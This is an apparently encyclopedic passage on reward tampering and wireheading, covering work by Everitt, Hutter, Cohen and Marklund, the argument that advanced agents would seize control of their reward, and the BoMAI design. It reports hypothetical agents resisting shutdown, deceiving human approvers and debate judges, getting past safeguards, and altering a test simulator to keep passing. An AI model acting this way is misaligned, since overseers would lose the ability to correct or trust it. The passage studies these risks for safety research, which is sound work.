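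One way to build such an agent is *direct learning*. The agent treats the intended reward function as an unknown fact and the user's feedback as evidence about it. In the grid, if the agent knows the user is trustworthy, it goes to the user as soon as possible and then collects diamonds. It cannot change what the user intended, and the feedback affects its utility only through its later decisions. The agent therefore has an incentive to influence the feedback only to make the feedback more informative. This incentive is mostly desirable, but Everitt and colleagues note that it could lead the agent to interrogate the user by force.

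Direct learning is also difficult for the designer, who has to specify how likely each piece of feedback is under each possible intention. The agent never observes the intended reward, so it cannot learn these probabilities from experience. Designers commonly assume that users pursue their goals more or less rationally, but feedback that the agent has tampered with may not fit that assumption. If the probabilities are wrong, the agent may also dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

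The other design uses a *counterfactual reward function*, the function the agent would now have if it had followed a fixed, safe policy. In the grid, the safe policy might be to walk to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can work out that this policy would have led to a reward for diamonds. It then collects diamonds, whatever has happened to the actual reward function. The designer does not have to specify how feedback relates to intentions, because the agent can learn how its behaviour affects the reward function. This requires that behaviour affect the reward function in the same way in the real and counterfactual cases.

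The calculation can require a lot of computation, and the agent may ignore corrections it ought to accept. For example, if the user notices a flaw in the reward function only because of something the agent has just done, the agent ignores the correction because the safe policy would never have exposed the flaw. Everitt and colleagues suggest building an agent that does not resist changes to its learning process, so that the user can replace the process if it causes trouble.

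### When the reward function is fooled

None of these designs deals with false inputs. Everitt and colleagues study this problem in another version of the grid, where the agent sees only four squares and the reward function counts the diamonds in the latest view of the goal area. The agent can add a fake diamond to its view by stepping on a special square, and the fakes stay in its view as it moves. It gets the most reward by filling all four squares of its view with fake diamonds and then going to the goal area.

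In principle, a reward function that depends on the agent's whole history could prevent this by rewarding the agent only if it takes the correct steps and then stops. But a designer who can write such a function already knows the solution and could program the agent to carry it out.

Hibbard's model-based utility (2012) is more practical. An agent that plans with a model of the world keeps a summary of everything it has seen, called its *belief state*, and uses it to predict what it will see next. The reward can be computed from this summary instead of the latest observation. In the grid, the agent can clear its view by trying to add a fifth fake. To predict what it would then see, its model has to keep track of where the real diamonds are. A reward function computed from this part of the belief state will not count the pictures as diamonds.

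Reading the belief state is the difficult part. Suppose an agent is 90% sure the world is in state 1 rather than state 2. One model might record this as (0.9, 0.1), and another, using the reverse order, as (0.1, 0.9). If further training replaces one encoding with the other, the same reward function will favour the opposite behaviour. An agent that plans for such changes may therefore try to preserve its world model, which could mean resisting improvements to its own understanding, while an agent that ignores them has no incentive to do so.

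The belief state also has to contain the relevant facts. Learning to predict observations does not require a model to distinguish real diamonds from fakes if no possible observation would reveal the difference.

Giving the reward function its own camera as a safeguard can instead increase the agent's incentive to tamper. An agent that shares a camera with its reward function needs accurate images to navigate, so feeding the camera false images would hinder the agent too. With separate cameras, the agent can feed false images to the reward function's camera and navigate with its own.

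### Reward as evidence

Two earlier papers examined an idea that also underlies direct learning. Perhaps an agent will leave its reward signal alone if it treats reward as evidence about what people want, and not as the thing to maximize. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, show that this change achieves nothing by itself. Their agent values an action *a* by

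$$V(a)=\sum_{u}\sum_{s}u(s)\sum_{r}C(u\mid r,s)\,B(r\mid s)\,B(s\mid a)$$

where *B* contains its predictions about the next state *s* and the reward *r* it will observe there, and *C* is its belief that *u* is the true utility function, given that state and reward. After observing *r*, the agent keeps only the utility functions that assign exactly *r* to the state. Its expected utility is therefore always equal to *r*, and it behaves just like an ordinary reward maximizer.

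In their chess example, the agent can keep a game level or lose it, and it can also set its reward sensor to any value. It gives probability 2/3 to the correct hypothesis that losing is worth −1, and 1/3 to the hypothesis that losing is worth +1. If the agent loses on purpose with its sensor stuck at +1, it will take the reading as proof that its user likes it to lose. It therefore values this plan at 1 and prefers it to keeping the game level, which is worth 0 under both hypotheses.

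Everitt and Hutter's solution restricts which actions the agent may take. An action is allowed only if, in every state it might lead to, the agent's predicted reward distribution *B*(*r* | *s*) equals the distribution *C*(*r* | *s*) implied by its beliefs about the user. An agent that plans to lose with a stuck sensor predicts a reward of +1 with certainty, but its beliefs about the user give +1 a probability of only 1/3, so the restriction rules out the plan. With a working sensor, losing has an expected reward of 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent keeps the game level.

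They prove that under this restriction the value of an action is simply

$$V(a)=\sum_{u}C(u)\sum_{s}u(s)\,B(s\mid a)$$

in which the observed reward no longer appears. The agent can still learn from the rewards it receives. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in a fridge, where deciding to look should not change anyone's estimate of whether there is milk, but seeing milk should. The designer does not need to list the actions that count as wireheading. In a toy test with 20 states, an ordinary agent always chose a state where its sensor was stuck at the maximum. Under most settings, the restriction left the new agent only states with an honest sensor.

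The theorem covers a single action followed by a single reward, and Everitt and Hutter left longer interactions for later work. It also requires the agent's two sets of beliefs to agree whenever its sensor is accurate, which a designer might arrange by calibrating them in a few states known to be safe. Two such states were enough in the toy test. The restriction still allows some faulty sensors. In a level game, for example, it allows a sensor stuck at 0 because both hypotheses predict 0 anyway.

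A more serious difficulty is that the agent may consider a utility function that assumes the user values a high sensor reading. Everitt and Hutter point out that this function agrees with every reward the agent receives, whether or not the sensor is accurate. No reward can be evidence against it, so only a low initial probability keeps it from affecting the agent's choices. The same problem limits Hibbard's proposal to base utility on the state of the world, which does not prevent tampering if the sensor is part of that state and the utility function rewards a high reading.

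### What a corrupted channel can teach

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, asked what any agent could learn from rewards that may be false. In their model, each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function determines the reward the agent observes there. They measure an agent's performance by its *regret*, which is how much less true reward it gets than the best policy for its environment would.

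If rewards can be corrupted in any way, no agent can be sure of doing well. Suppose a house robot can stand in the shower, where it observes a reward of 1, or bake cakes, where it observes 0. Both readings may be correct, or water may have damaged the sensor and another fault may affect the kitchen, so that the true rewards are reversed. The robot observes the same things in both cases, so it must behave the same way. If it spends a fraction *p* of its time in the shower, its average loss is 1 − *p* in the first case and *p* in the second. Its worst-case loss is therefore at least 1/2, which is half the most any policy can lose.

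The general theorem uses the same mirror argument. When all true reward functions and all corruptions are possible, the worst-case regret of every policy is at least half that of the worst policy. This is unsurprising, since the observed rewards then need not be related to the true ones, but it shows that any remedy requires an assumption about how corruption works.

Assuming that corruption is rare does not guarantee that an agent will perform well. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues construct environments in which at most two states are corrupt, many states have high true reward, and the agent can go anywhere and stay there. With 100 risky states, an ordinary reward maximizer can still lose 0.99 in true reward per step, and so can an agent that tries to maximize true reward and uses its observations only as evidence. After exploring, the second agent settles in whichever state looks best,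 but its observations would also fit a world in which that state is corrupt and nearly worthless. Because the agent learns about a state's reward only while it is there, it would never discover the corruption.

*Decoupled feedback* removes this limitation by letting the agent learn the reward of one state while it is in another. Suppose there are two states and at most one is corrupt. In each state, the agent receives reports that state 1 is worth 0 and state 2 is worth 1. If either report were false, both states would be corrupt, so the agent can trust the reports. With ordinary feedback, it would observe 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2, and could rule out only that both observations are false, leaving three of the four possible pairs of true rewards.

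More generally, suppose that at most *q* states are corrupt. The agent can learn a state's true reward if it gets feedback about that state from a state known to be safe, or from more than 2*q* states, since a majority of those must be correct. If every state meets one of these conditions, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues prove that the agent can learn all the true rewards in finite expected time, and that its average regret goes to zero. For example, the house robot could ask someone in the kitchen how valuable it is to stand in the shower.

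Some sources of feedback meet this condition more easily than others. A supervisor can assess any situation once the robot is safely back in the lab, and stories can describe almost anything from almost anywhere. People's actions are less reliable because they mostly reveal the value of states within easy reach. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that learns from a person's actions but misreads them in one state, concludes that the person prefers that state, and stays there. Learning directly from human actions can therefore fail in much the same way as learning from reward, although the example is harder to construct.

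The proof assumes that corruption depends only on where the agent is, that the corruption never changes, and that the agent always knows its own state. An agent that builds a delusion box and carries it around breaks these assumptions, and the paper lists this case as an open problem. The proof also assumes that the supervisor's judgement is sound and that only its transmission can fail. Researchers later turned the idea into a training method called decoupled approval and tested it on trained agents.

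Without richer feedback, an agent can limit the damage by optimizing less aggressively. A *quantilising* agent picks at random among the states whose observed reward exceeds some threshold. If good states are common and at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, its average regret is at most about 0.06. In a small grid with four goal squares and one corrupt square, a standard learning algorithm observed an average reward of about 0.92 but earned a true reward of 0.009. A quantilising agent observed about the same reward and earned a true reward of 0.765. With one goal square and the same threshold, its true reward fell to 0.049, so the method depends on good states greatly outnumbering corrupt ones.

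### Cohen's objections

The AI safety researcher Michael Cohen challenges several of these remedies in his essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* (2022). He argues that an agent that optimizes its current reward function would still try to control that function's inputs. It might create other agents that gain power and make sure it receives whatever observations score highest. Everitt and colleagues agree that optimizing the current reward function does not prevent input tampering, so they combine it with belief-based rewards. Cohen considers this addition unworkable because it requires designers to give the agent a perfect, handmade model of the world.

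Everitt and colleagues allow the agent to learn its model and require only that the reward function can interpret the resulting beliefs. This condition is hard to meet. Designers who write the model themselves know which part of it represents a diamond, for example, but they have to understand the world well enough to write it. If the agent learns the model, they have to find the diamond in a representation that they did not choose and that may change with further training. The proposal shows what would remove the incentive to tamper, but leaves the hardest part of the work to the designers.

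Cohen's other objection is that reward function tampering is a "phantom" problem for agents that plan with a world model. If such an agent already knows its reward function, it does not need to model the function as part of the world, so it will never represent the function as something its actions could change and will not try to change it. He accepts that a model-free agent might try to change its reward function.

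For an agent of this kind, Cohen is right, and his argument largely agrees with Everitt and colleagues. Their agent that ignores future changes to its reward function scores predicted states with its current function and makes no predictions about later ones. Cohen in effect describes the same design and adds that nobody has a good reason to build anything else. There are two exceptions. An agent that takes account of how its future self will behave has to model changes to its reward function, and it may then resist correction. AIXI is not given its reward function and has to infer where its rewards come from. Cohen notes that, for such an agent, asking what its reward function is amounts to asking how to act on the world to get reward.

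He also doubts that feedback about hypothetical situations can solve the problem. Suppose a person judges a long sequence of actions and observations that the agent has not carried out. Some of the actions secretly start programs that take control elsewhere, while the observations continue to look normal. The person will probably rate the sequence highly, and the agent will learn to produce results that look good to someone who sees only its actions and observations. This is a serious problem for decoupled feedback, because the proof that it works assumes that a supervisor in a safe place can tell how good another state really is. Misleading evidence can still fool a supervisor who is out of the agent's reach.

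Cohen is more hopeful about counterfactual rewards when the agent works them out for itself, as in a version from Everitt's 2018 doctoral thesis. That agent estimates what rewards it would have seen under a safe policy, and judges its plans by what it would have learned from them. The safe policy presumably never interferes with the reward signal, so the agent cannot tell from these rewards whether its goal is a good state of the world or a high value of the signal. It also cannot run an experiment to find out, so it has to give some weight to both possibilities. A very capable agent might then satisfy both almost completely, by taking control of the signal while also doing what its designers wanted. Cohen considers this a possible route to safety whose only major theoretical gap is the amount of computation it needs. Its main drawback, in his view, is that once the agent departs from the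 safe policy to do something useful, it permanently loses the chance to learn some facts about its goal.

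## The 2022 argument that advanced agents would seize control of their reward

Cohen's objections to these remedies rest on an argument he made earlier in 2022 with Hutter and Osborne. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* concludes that a very capable agent would take over whatever process provides its reward. Ring and Orseau had assumed that their agents would explore until they found a delusion box. In the 2022 argument, an agent has a reason to look for one, because it cannot otherwise tell what its reward depends on.

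### A box, a camera and a sheet of paper

Suppose a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the world is. The box is always right, so the designers have chosen a good measure. A camera points at the display, a program reads the digits, and the agent receives the result as its reward. The agent isn't given a model of the world, so it has to learn how its actions affect the number.

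In an article for The Conversation, Cohen and his co-authors say the agent should eventually notice that its past rewards have always matched both the number on the box and the number the camera saw. In an interview about the paper, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen calls the hypothesis that reward depends on the box's number the *distal model*, because the box is far from the agent's own computation, and the hypothesis that it depends on the number the camera sees the *proximal model*, because the camera is nearer. Both models explain the agent's history equally well as long as nothing comes between box and camera. But an agent that believes the distal model will try to improve the world, while one that believes the proximal model will try to control what the camera sees.

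The agent can test the distal model against the proximal model by putting a sheet of paper with 0.9 written on it in front of the camera while the box displays 0.7. The distal model predicts a reward of 0.7, the number on the box, and the proximal model predicts 0.9, the number the camera sees. The agent receives 0.9, which rules out the distal model, so it turns to maximizing the number the camera sees.

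The test can have only one result, because the agent's program treats whatever arrives through the camera as reward. Tampering with the wire behind the camera could refute the camera model, but a model in which reward is the number on the wire would still fit the data. Some model of this kind always will, just as no reward could refute Everitt and Hutter's hypothesis that the user values a high sensor reading.

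### When the test pays

A rational agent will run the test only if it expects to gain more than it loses. Suppose the agent gives each model a probability of one half and usually gets a reward of 0.7 per step, out of a maximum of 1.0. It loses one full step of reward, or 0.7, by running the test. If the proximal model is right, the agent can then hold its reward at 1.0, a gain of 0.3 per step. If the distal model is right, its reward returns to 0.7.

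| Steps the agent cares about | Expected gain from testing | Cost | Does it test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | ½ × 0.3 × 2 = 0.3 | 0.7 | No |
| 6 | ½ × 0.3 × 5 = 0.75 | 0.7 | Barely |
| 1,000 | ½ × 0.3 × 999 ≈ 150 | 0.7 | Yes |

Over 1,000 steps, the test is worthwhile if the agent gives the proximal model a probability above about 1 in 430. Under a prior like AIXI's, each additional bit in a model's description halves its weight, so the agent would test only if the proximal model's description were at most eight bits longer than the alternative's. Doubling the number of steps allows about one more bit.

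The calculation leaves out the operators, who might see the paper and switch the agent off. Suppose they do so with probability *q*, after which the agent receives nothing. Over 1,000 steps, the expected reward from testing is then about (1 − *q*) × 849, compared with 700 for carrying on as usual, so the agent tests only if *q* is below about 18%. A longer horizon hardly changes this limit, because the agent also loses more reward if it is switched off. A patient agent therefore has a reason to test, but also to look for a test that nobody will object to.

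### The six assumptions

In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen quotes the paper's six assumptions and defends each one. In plain words, they are:

| | Assumption | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about an unfamiliar environment at least as well as a person does. | The agent thinks of both models. |
| 2 | It probably understands what learning costs and what it is worth, and acts accordingly. | It tests the models if that pays. |
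| 3 | It probably has no large built-in bias towards the distal model. | The proximal model is plausible enough to be worth testing. |
| 4 | A test costs little according to both models. | The agent runs the test and adopts the proximal model. |
| 5 | If we can find no theoretical argument that something is impossible, an agent with a rich enough choice of actions can probably do it. | There is some way to take lasting control of the reward. |
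| 6 | A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one at any game that it is possible to win. | People cannot stop it. |

The most basic objection to assumption 1 is that a trained system may not be trying to get reward at all, so it need not form hypotheses about where its reward comes from. Cohen answers with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to use its first attempts to find out what raises the score, and then do those things. He argues that an agent that has learned this strategy would at least consider it elsewhere. The paper's own example is an agent that talks to a depressed patient. Such an agent could hardly do better than a human therapist unless it was at least as good at guessing what caused the depression and what might relieve it.

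The best counterexample to assumption 2 is an agent that Cohen designed, which is too pessimistic to run such tests. He accepts that some developers may also avoid the assumption by accident when they train an agent to stay close to human behaviour, but he expects them to loosen that restriction once agents can do much better than people. That prediction depends on what developers will want, and it could be wrong if cautious agents are useful enough. Cohen also thinks it is hard for an agent to act very competently while choosing badly what to learn about.

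Assumption 3 depends heavily on the agent's surroundings, and Cohen thinks it would be false for an agent that has only seen chessboards and played chess. The distal model is short because it only has to describe a chessboard and a reward for winning. The proximal model has to describe the Earth, a computer that simulates chess games, and a memory cell that records who won. By the arithmetic above, a gap of nine bits between the models would stop a test over 1,000 steps, and the gap here would surely be far larger. The agent would also find it hard to design an experiment, since it can only move pieces. It might have to use its pawns to send a message to the people watching.

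Many useful problems resemble chess in this respect. Cohen mentions AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and AlphaTensor, which searches for faster ways to multiply matrices. Both work in small artificial worlds. He replies that people had to notice that these problems were worth solving in the real world, and that a very advanced agent could find such problems better than we can. Its operators would then have little reason to confine it to one of them. He also expects developers to start from pre-trained models of the world, which makes the proximal model easy to add because the agent already has the concepts of a camera and a computer. This expectation fits today's agents well, since developers mostly build them on language models trained on a large share of the internet.

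The interviewers at Hear This Idea asked whether designers could hold paper in front of the camera during training and press a button that means "ignore this reward", to teach the agent that the paper does not count. Cohen points out that the agent could adopt a slightly longer proximal model, in which reward is what the camera sees unless someone presses the button. Each lesson of this kind would put the proximal model at a greater disadvantage, because the distal model stays the same length. He does not rule out that enough lessons would make the agent disregard the proximal model, and he would like others to study the idea. In the illustration, designers would need a handicap of nine bits for a horizon of 1,000 steps, but 19 bits for a million. They would also have to know which of the many proximal models to handicap.

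Cohen's general defence of assumption 3 is that dismissing reasonable hypotheses without evidence is dogmatic, and that dogmatism makes agents less competent. This argument works well against a blanket bias towards simple explanations of reward, but less well against a narrow bias that designers introduce on purpose, because an agent could be dogmatic about the source of its reward and open-minded about everything else.

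Assumption 4 would fail if the operators could make every possible test require a large sacrifice from the agent. Cohen considers this unlikely, because the operators would have to anticipate everything a cleverer agent might try. He also regards a short horizon as a straightforward reason to doubt the assumption, since a test takes up a larger share of a short future.

### Agents that cannot run the test

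In his follow-up essay, Cohen acknowledges that the paper left out the assumption that a test is possible. Suppose an agent learns from rewards for a while and then permanently stops seeing them. It still tries to maximize the rewards it would have received, but from then on the two models make the same predictions about everything it can observe. He treats this as technically a failure of assumption 4, because an impossible test has infinite cost.

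Like Everitt's agent with counterfactual rewards, the agent has to act on both models at once. In the magic box example, it would protect a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera, and also make the world better to raise the number on the box. Because rewards cannot exceed 1, neither aim can outweigh the other.

Cohen mentions two other designs in which an agent can learn only a limited amount about its goal. An agent that Rohin Shah and colleagues proposed in 2019 looks at the state of the world when it was switched on, assumes that someone arranged the world that way on purpose, and infers what they wanted. In *inverse reward design*, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, an agent treats its training reward function as evidence about another one that it never sees. Both agents need to know what else people could have done when they shaped the world or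 chose the training rewards. Cohen reports that he has tried to specify these alternatives and found no satisfying way to do it, even in theory.

Cohen expects few developers to choose any of these designs without a good reason, because continual learning makes agents more capable.

### From controlling reward to competing for energy

Like Ring and Orseau's deluded agent, an agent that holds a sheet of paper in front of a camera is dangerous because it has to protect its source of reward. The reward cannot exceed 1, so once the camera sees a 1, the agent can only increase its expected reward by making it more certain that the camera will keep seeing a 1. The article in The Conversation lists asteroids, cosmic rays and "meddling humans" among the things that might damage the camera. The agent can always reduce these risks a little further by using more energy.

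The improvement would soon seem too small for a person to bother with. In the interview, Cohen considers an agent that can raise its chance of maximum reward over the next million years from 1 − 10<sup>−6</sup> to 1 − 10<sup>−7</sup>, a difference of less than one in a million. The agent has no other use for the energy, so it takes the better odds. People would want some of that energy to grow food, but according to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, the agent would leave them none.

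This part of the argument needs assumptions 5 and 6. The paper relies on assumption 5, rather than a specific example, to say that some plan for taking over the world probably exists, because nobody has an argument that none does. The lack of such an argument is weak evidence for any particular plan, but the agent needs only one that works, and it can search through far more plans than its operators can. Cohen's main doubt about the argument comes from thinking that engineers could feasibly enclose an agent and its operator so securely that there would be an argument against every such plan. But he thinks this would be so inconvenient that few developers would do it unless forced to.

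Changing the memory cell that stores its reward might be simpler for the agent, but Cohen argues that this would not be enough. If people noticed, they would shut the agent down, and no model of the world predicts high reward from a computer that is switched off. The agent would still need to secure the computer, so it gains little by targeting the memory cell instead. For the same reason, he doubts that a somewhat weaker agent would cause a smaller disaster, since an agent that cannot take over the world would lose reward by trying and would do better to behave.

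The step from wanting security to using all available energy is weaker than the step before it. Cohen himself says that an agent that is almost certain of maximum reward should become wary of doing anything new, such as taking apart its own computer, because something might go wrong. Building ever larger defences is also new and carries the same risk. For the conclusion to hold, each additional use of energy has to remove more risk than it creates. An agent could plausibly stop well short of using all available energy and still do enormous harm, since it would have to make sure that people could never interfere.

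### Could people, or other agents, stop it?

Cohen acknowledges that Assumption 6 is close to a definition of "sufficiently advanced". He says that anyone who thinks no agent will ever be so much better than people at gaining control of resources should conclude that dangerous agents will never exist, not that they will exist and lose. He makes no claim about agents that are only as clever as Einstein, or about how long it will take to build better ones.

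The harder objection is that people would have other advanced agents on their side. Cohen answers that if those agents also satisfy the first four assumptions, they too would take control of their reward if they could. The most advanced agent would only have to tell them that it is about to secure maximum reward for all of them permanently, and they would have no reason to object. Rewarding one agent for thwarting another may work for a time, but Cohen compares this to two people throwing basketballs at the same hoop from opposite sides and hoping that the balls collide every time. His answer does not cover protective agents that violate one of the assumptions, such as agents that imitate people. Such an agent would not want the promised reward, though it might not be clever enough to detect the plan.

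Cohen's essay applies similar reasoning to several other safeguards:

- **Human approval.** Asking a person to approve each action forces the agent to choose actions that look harmless. It would have to do so anyway, since nobody can take over the world if others notice early on.
- **An off switch.** An agent designed to ignore the switch would not resist it, but the switch would not stop any helper agents it had already started.
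- **Reading the agent's predictions.** Suppose the designers never give a reward above 0.9. If the agent's model predicts rewards of 1, they can infer that it expects to take control. But if they train it to avoid setting off this alarm, it will simply take control and give itself as much as it can below the limit.
- **Debate.** Two agents argue for opposite answers, and a human judge rewards the winner. Either agent could gain by tricking the judge into running a program that takes control and settles the debate.

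He thinks the third safeguard could still be valuable if the designers shut down the agent at the first alarm and never train against the alarm. They would be left with "the ashes of a supercomputer", but they could try again. In discussing debate, he says more generally that he would prefer a method with a 20% chance of always being safe to one with an independent 80% chance of being safe each time people use it. The second method has less than a 17% chance of being safe eight times in a row.

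All these replies assume that the agent can find a plan that gets past the safeguard. They apply assumption 5 to each safeguard but provide no separate evidence for the assumption. If an agent is only slightly more capable than its overseers, a safeguard that rules out most plans might rule out every plan the agent can find.

### Learning the goal from people's behaviour

Reward is only one way to tell an agent what people want. In an *assistance game*, a person and an AI assistant share a reward function that only the person knows, so the assistant has to learn it. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) notes that in optimal solutions to these games, the person teaches and the assistant learns without the designer asking for either. *AssistanceZero* (2025), which presents a way to train assistants for these games, argues that assistance games remove incentives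 for deception.

According to Cohen and colleagues, approximate solutions to assistance games can fail in an analogous way. In the interview, Cohen explains the problem for *inverse reinforcement learning*, a closely related method in which an agent watches what people do, infers a goal that would explain their actions, and then pursues it. The agent receives its evidence through some machine, which might record what people do and send it the recordings.

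One explanation, the distal model, is that people acted to get the things they care about. But each time they acted, the machine also recorded human-like behaviour, so the agent could suppose that producing this record was the purpose. An agent that adopted this proximal model would take over the machine and make sure it kept recording human-like behaviour forever. As before, the agent has a reason to find out which model is right, although the experiment would look different.

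The proximal model is less natural here than in the camera example. People obviously do not cook dinner to fill a recording device, and an agent that knows anything about people might give that idea almost no weight. Cohen concedes that assumption 3 may be more likely to fail in this setting. In an assistance game, the assistant is also told from the start that the reward function belongs to the person. The disagreement with *AssistanceZero* is largely about whether a real-world agent would keep to that description. The assistant in the game is uncertain about what the person wants, while the agent in Cohen's argument is also uncertain about how those wants relate to the data. Designers cannot settle this second uncertainty by writing the rules of a game unless they can also tell the agent which events in the world count as the person's actions.

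Cohen also considers other kinds of information, such as designers telling an agent how valuable each of its possible actions is. Designers cannot work out the long-term value of a very creative plan, so they could only say how promising it looks to them, and the agent would learn to do what a person would consider most promising. Cohen thinks this would make the agent about as safe and as capable as one that imitates a thoughtful person. Telling it which of two actions is better would have the same effect. He concludes that the kind of information matters less than the agent's ignorance of how the world produces it.

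### One author's odds

Cohen wrote his essay for a prize that the Future Fund, a philanthropic organization, offered for work on the probability of an AI catastrophe. He took the question to be whether AI would ever cause one if people built human-level AI by 2070. He listed the ways in which humanity might survive the development of agents capable of taking over the world, and gave each one a deliberately optimistic probability:

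| Way to survive | Credence |
|---|---|
| Governments ban dangerous agents and enforce the ban | 20% |
| One group, or a few, stop everyone else by using conventional means or weaker AI | 15% |
| One group, or a few, stop everyone else by using a very advanced AI that breaks an assumption | 13% |
| Fewer than ten groups run such agents carelessly | 3% |
| Every such agent happens to break at least one assumption | 10% |
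| **Total** | **61%** |

This leaves at least a 39% chance of catastrophe. Adding the figures is optimistic because it assumes that no two of the five could happen together. If they were independent, the chance of at least one happening would be about 48%. Cohen warns readers not to assume that his real credences are close to these figures.

Unlike the paper, Cohen's probability estimates were not peer reviewed. For example, Cohen gives a 60% chance that the United States would pass a suitable law and 75% for China, but only 30% that all the places where such research could flourish would do so. These are guesses about politics that the argument about the camera does not support, so a reader can accept the argument and reject the estimates.

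Cohen's 10% for the last way to survive depends more directly on the argument. He asks whether an assumption would fail for every agent, because one exception could be enough to kill everyone. That would be unlikely if failures were scattered at random among many agents. He gives a 40% chance that assumption 2 fails for at least 40% of agents, but only a 5% chance that it fails for at least 90%. However, an assumption could also fail for a reason that applies to all agents. If the critics of assumption 1 are right about how training works, that assumption might fail for every agent. Cohen gives only a 10% chance that it fails for even 5% of agents, so a reader who takes the critics seriously should arrive at a very different total.

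The argument is also narrower than the paper's title suggests. According to a profile of Michael Cohen by the AI safety organization LawZero, the result applies to algorithms that explicitly plan over the long term with a learned model of the world, and only "subject to several assumptions".

### Catastrophe from a fixed objective

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion without relying on uncertainty about where reward comes from. It studies an agent whose designer gives it a reward function once, before it learns about its environment. The function is *consequentialist*, meaning that it scores outcomes and ignores how the agent brought them about, and it is only an approximation, or proxy, of what the designer wants. The agent then learns how its environment works and chooses the policy that gets the highest proxy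 reward.

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by reference to two values. The *contemporary value*, *V*<sub>0</sub>, is the best expected result from a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the designer's wishes. A robot with such a policy would probably just fall over, leaving the world roughly as it was. The *primordial value*, *V̄*, is the best expected result from a capable agent pursuing an objective that contains no information about the designer's wishes. Such an agent might rearrange the world completely, and almost any rearrangement would be bad for people. Marklund and colleagues count a result as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold *V*<sup>†</sup> between these two values.

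Their main theorem says how much the proxy has to convey about the true reward function if the agent is to stay above the threshold:

$$I(r^*;\hat r)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\;d_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\bar V+\bar\sigma/2)\right)$$

The left side is the information, in bits, that the proxy *r̂* contains about the true reward *r*\*. On the right, *p*<sub>att</sub> is the highest probability, over all outcomes, that a capable agent could bring that outcome about, averaged over the environments it might be in. The other factor measures how far the threshold lies above what an arbitrary objective would achieve, where *σ̄* is the standard deviation of that result. This factor grows with the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome. The right side includes 1/*p*<sub>att</sub> because the designer does not know which outcomes will be attainable,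 and so has to specify many safe ones in case most prove unattainable.

Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and *V̄* + *σ̄*/2 is 0.001. The second factor is then about 4 bits. If no outcome is attainable with a probability above one in a billion, the designer has to convey at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. A computer can easily handle that much data, though it would be a lot to write by hand. The requirement becomes impractical only if good outcomes are far rarer than this. Marklund and colleagues think they are, because they define an outcome as a whole history of observations, and nearly all conceivable histories are worthless. For an agent that maintains a company's software, they suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might need to specify millions or billions of outcomes.

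The theorem depends on two strong conditions. The first is that knowing which outcomes are attainable gives no information about which are valuable. This is doubtful, since people tend to want things they have some chance of getting. The second is that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is good gives no information about any other, however similar. A second theorem relaxes this condition by sorting outcomes into groups whose members all have the same value, but the groups are still independent of each other. Human preferences have much more structure than that. A single rule, such as that everyone should remain alive, rules out a vast number of outcomes in many different groups. Marklund and colleagues leave more realistic kinds of generalization to later work, and how much their result matters in practice depends on how much these reduce the number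 of bits.

The paper's example of a catastrophe involves a coding agent that runs an electricity grid. Its proxy reward depends on the number of outages and on whether its code passes tests in a simulator. Most outages happen because protective systems shut down equipment when a sensor reading exceeds a limit, so the agent raises the limits. To keep passing the tests, it changes the simulator. These changes reduce the number of outages but increase the risk of a disastrous blackout. The designer could fix either problem after noticing it, but could not prevent every such problem.

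The change to the simulator is reward tampering, but the theorem doesn't require tampering. In Cohen's argument, the box measures exactly what people want, and the problem begins when the agent tries to determine whether its reward comes from the box or the camera. He dislikes the term "specification gaming" because it suggests that a more careful specification would solve the problem. Marklund and colleagues blame the specification itself. Their agent is certain of its objective and runs no test, and it can do badly enough to count as a catastrophe without seizing the world's energy.

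Both arguments attribute the danger to the agent's competence, and in both, limiting what the agent can do reduces the danger. Marklund and colleagues prove that even a proxy with very little information can do better than the contemporary value if the agent optimizes it only gently, provided that some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others. They call this Goldilocks' Law. Developers already limit optimization by stopping training early or by keeping a model close to an earlier version of itself. The theorems do not settle what happens when developers freeze a trained system before deploying it, since such a system is not explicitly optimizing anything.

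Marklund and colleagues also leave open whether a designer could avoid catastrophe by updating the objective as the agent works. They consider this promising because the designer could react to what the agent does and the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of. In Cohen's argument, the same arrangement makes the agent dangerous, because an agent that keeps receiving evidence about its goal can test where the evidence comes from and has a reason to take control of the source.

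## Limiting the horizon: the boxed myopic agent

An agent that cares only about its next few rewards has little reason to test where they come from and no time to benefit from a takeover. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) presents a variant of AIXI based on this idea, called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). BoMAI is *myopic* because it cares only about reward within a short, fixed period. An *unambitious* agent, in the paper's sense, has nothing to gain from power over the outside world.

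### A room, an operator and a door

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. In each step, it prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. Each episode has a fixed number of steps. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and BoMAI receives 0 for every remaining step. The next episode starts only when an operator returns and the door locks again.

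BoMAI chooses its actions to maximize only the current episode's reward. It can influence the outside world only through the operator, who first has to open the door, and by then the episode's rewards are final. Nothing BoMAI causes outside can therefore raise that reward. In a 100-step episode with a typical reward of 0.7 per step, BoMAI loses 42 units of reward if the operator leaves after step 40, so it has an incentive to keep the operator in the room.

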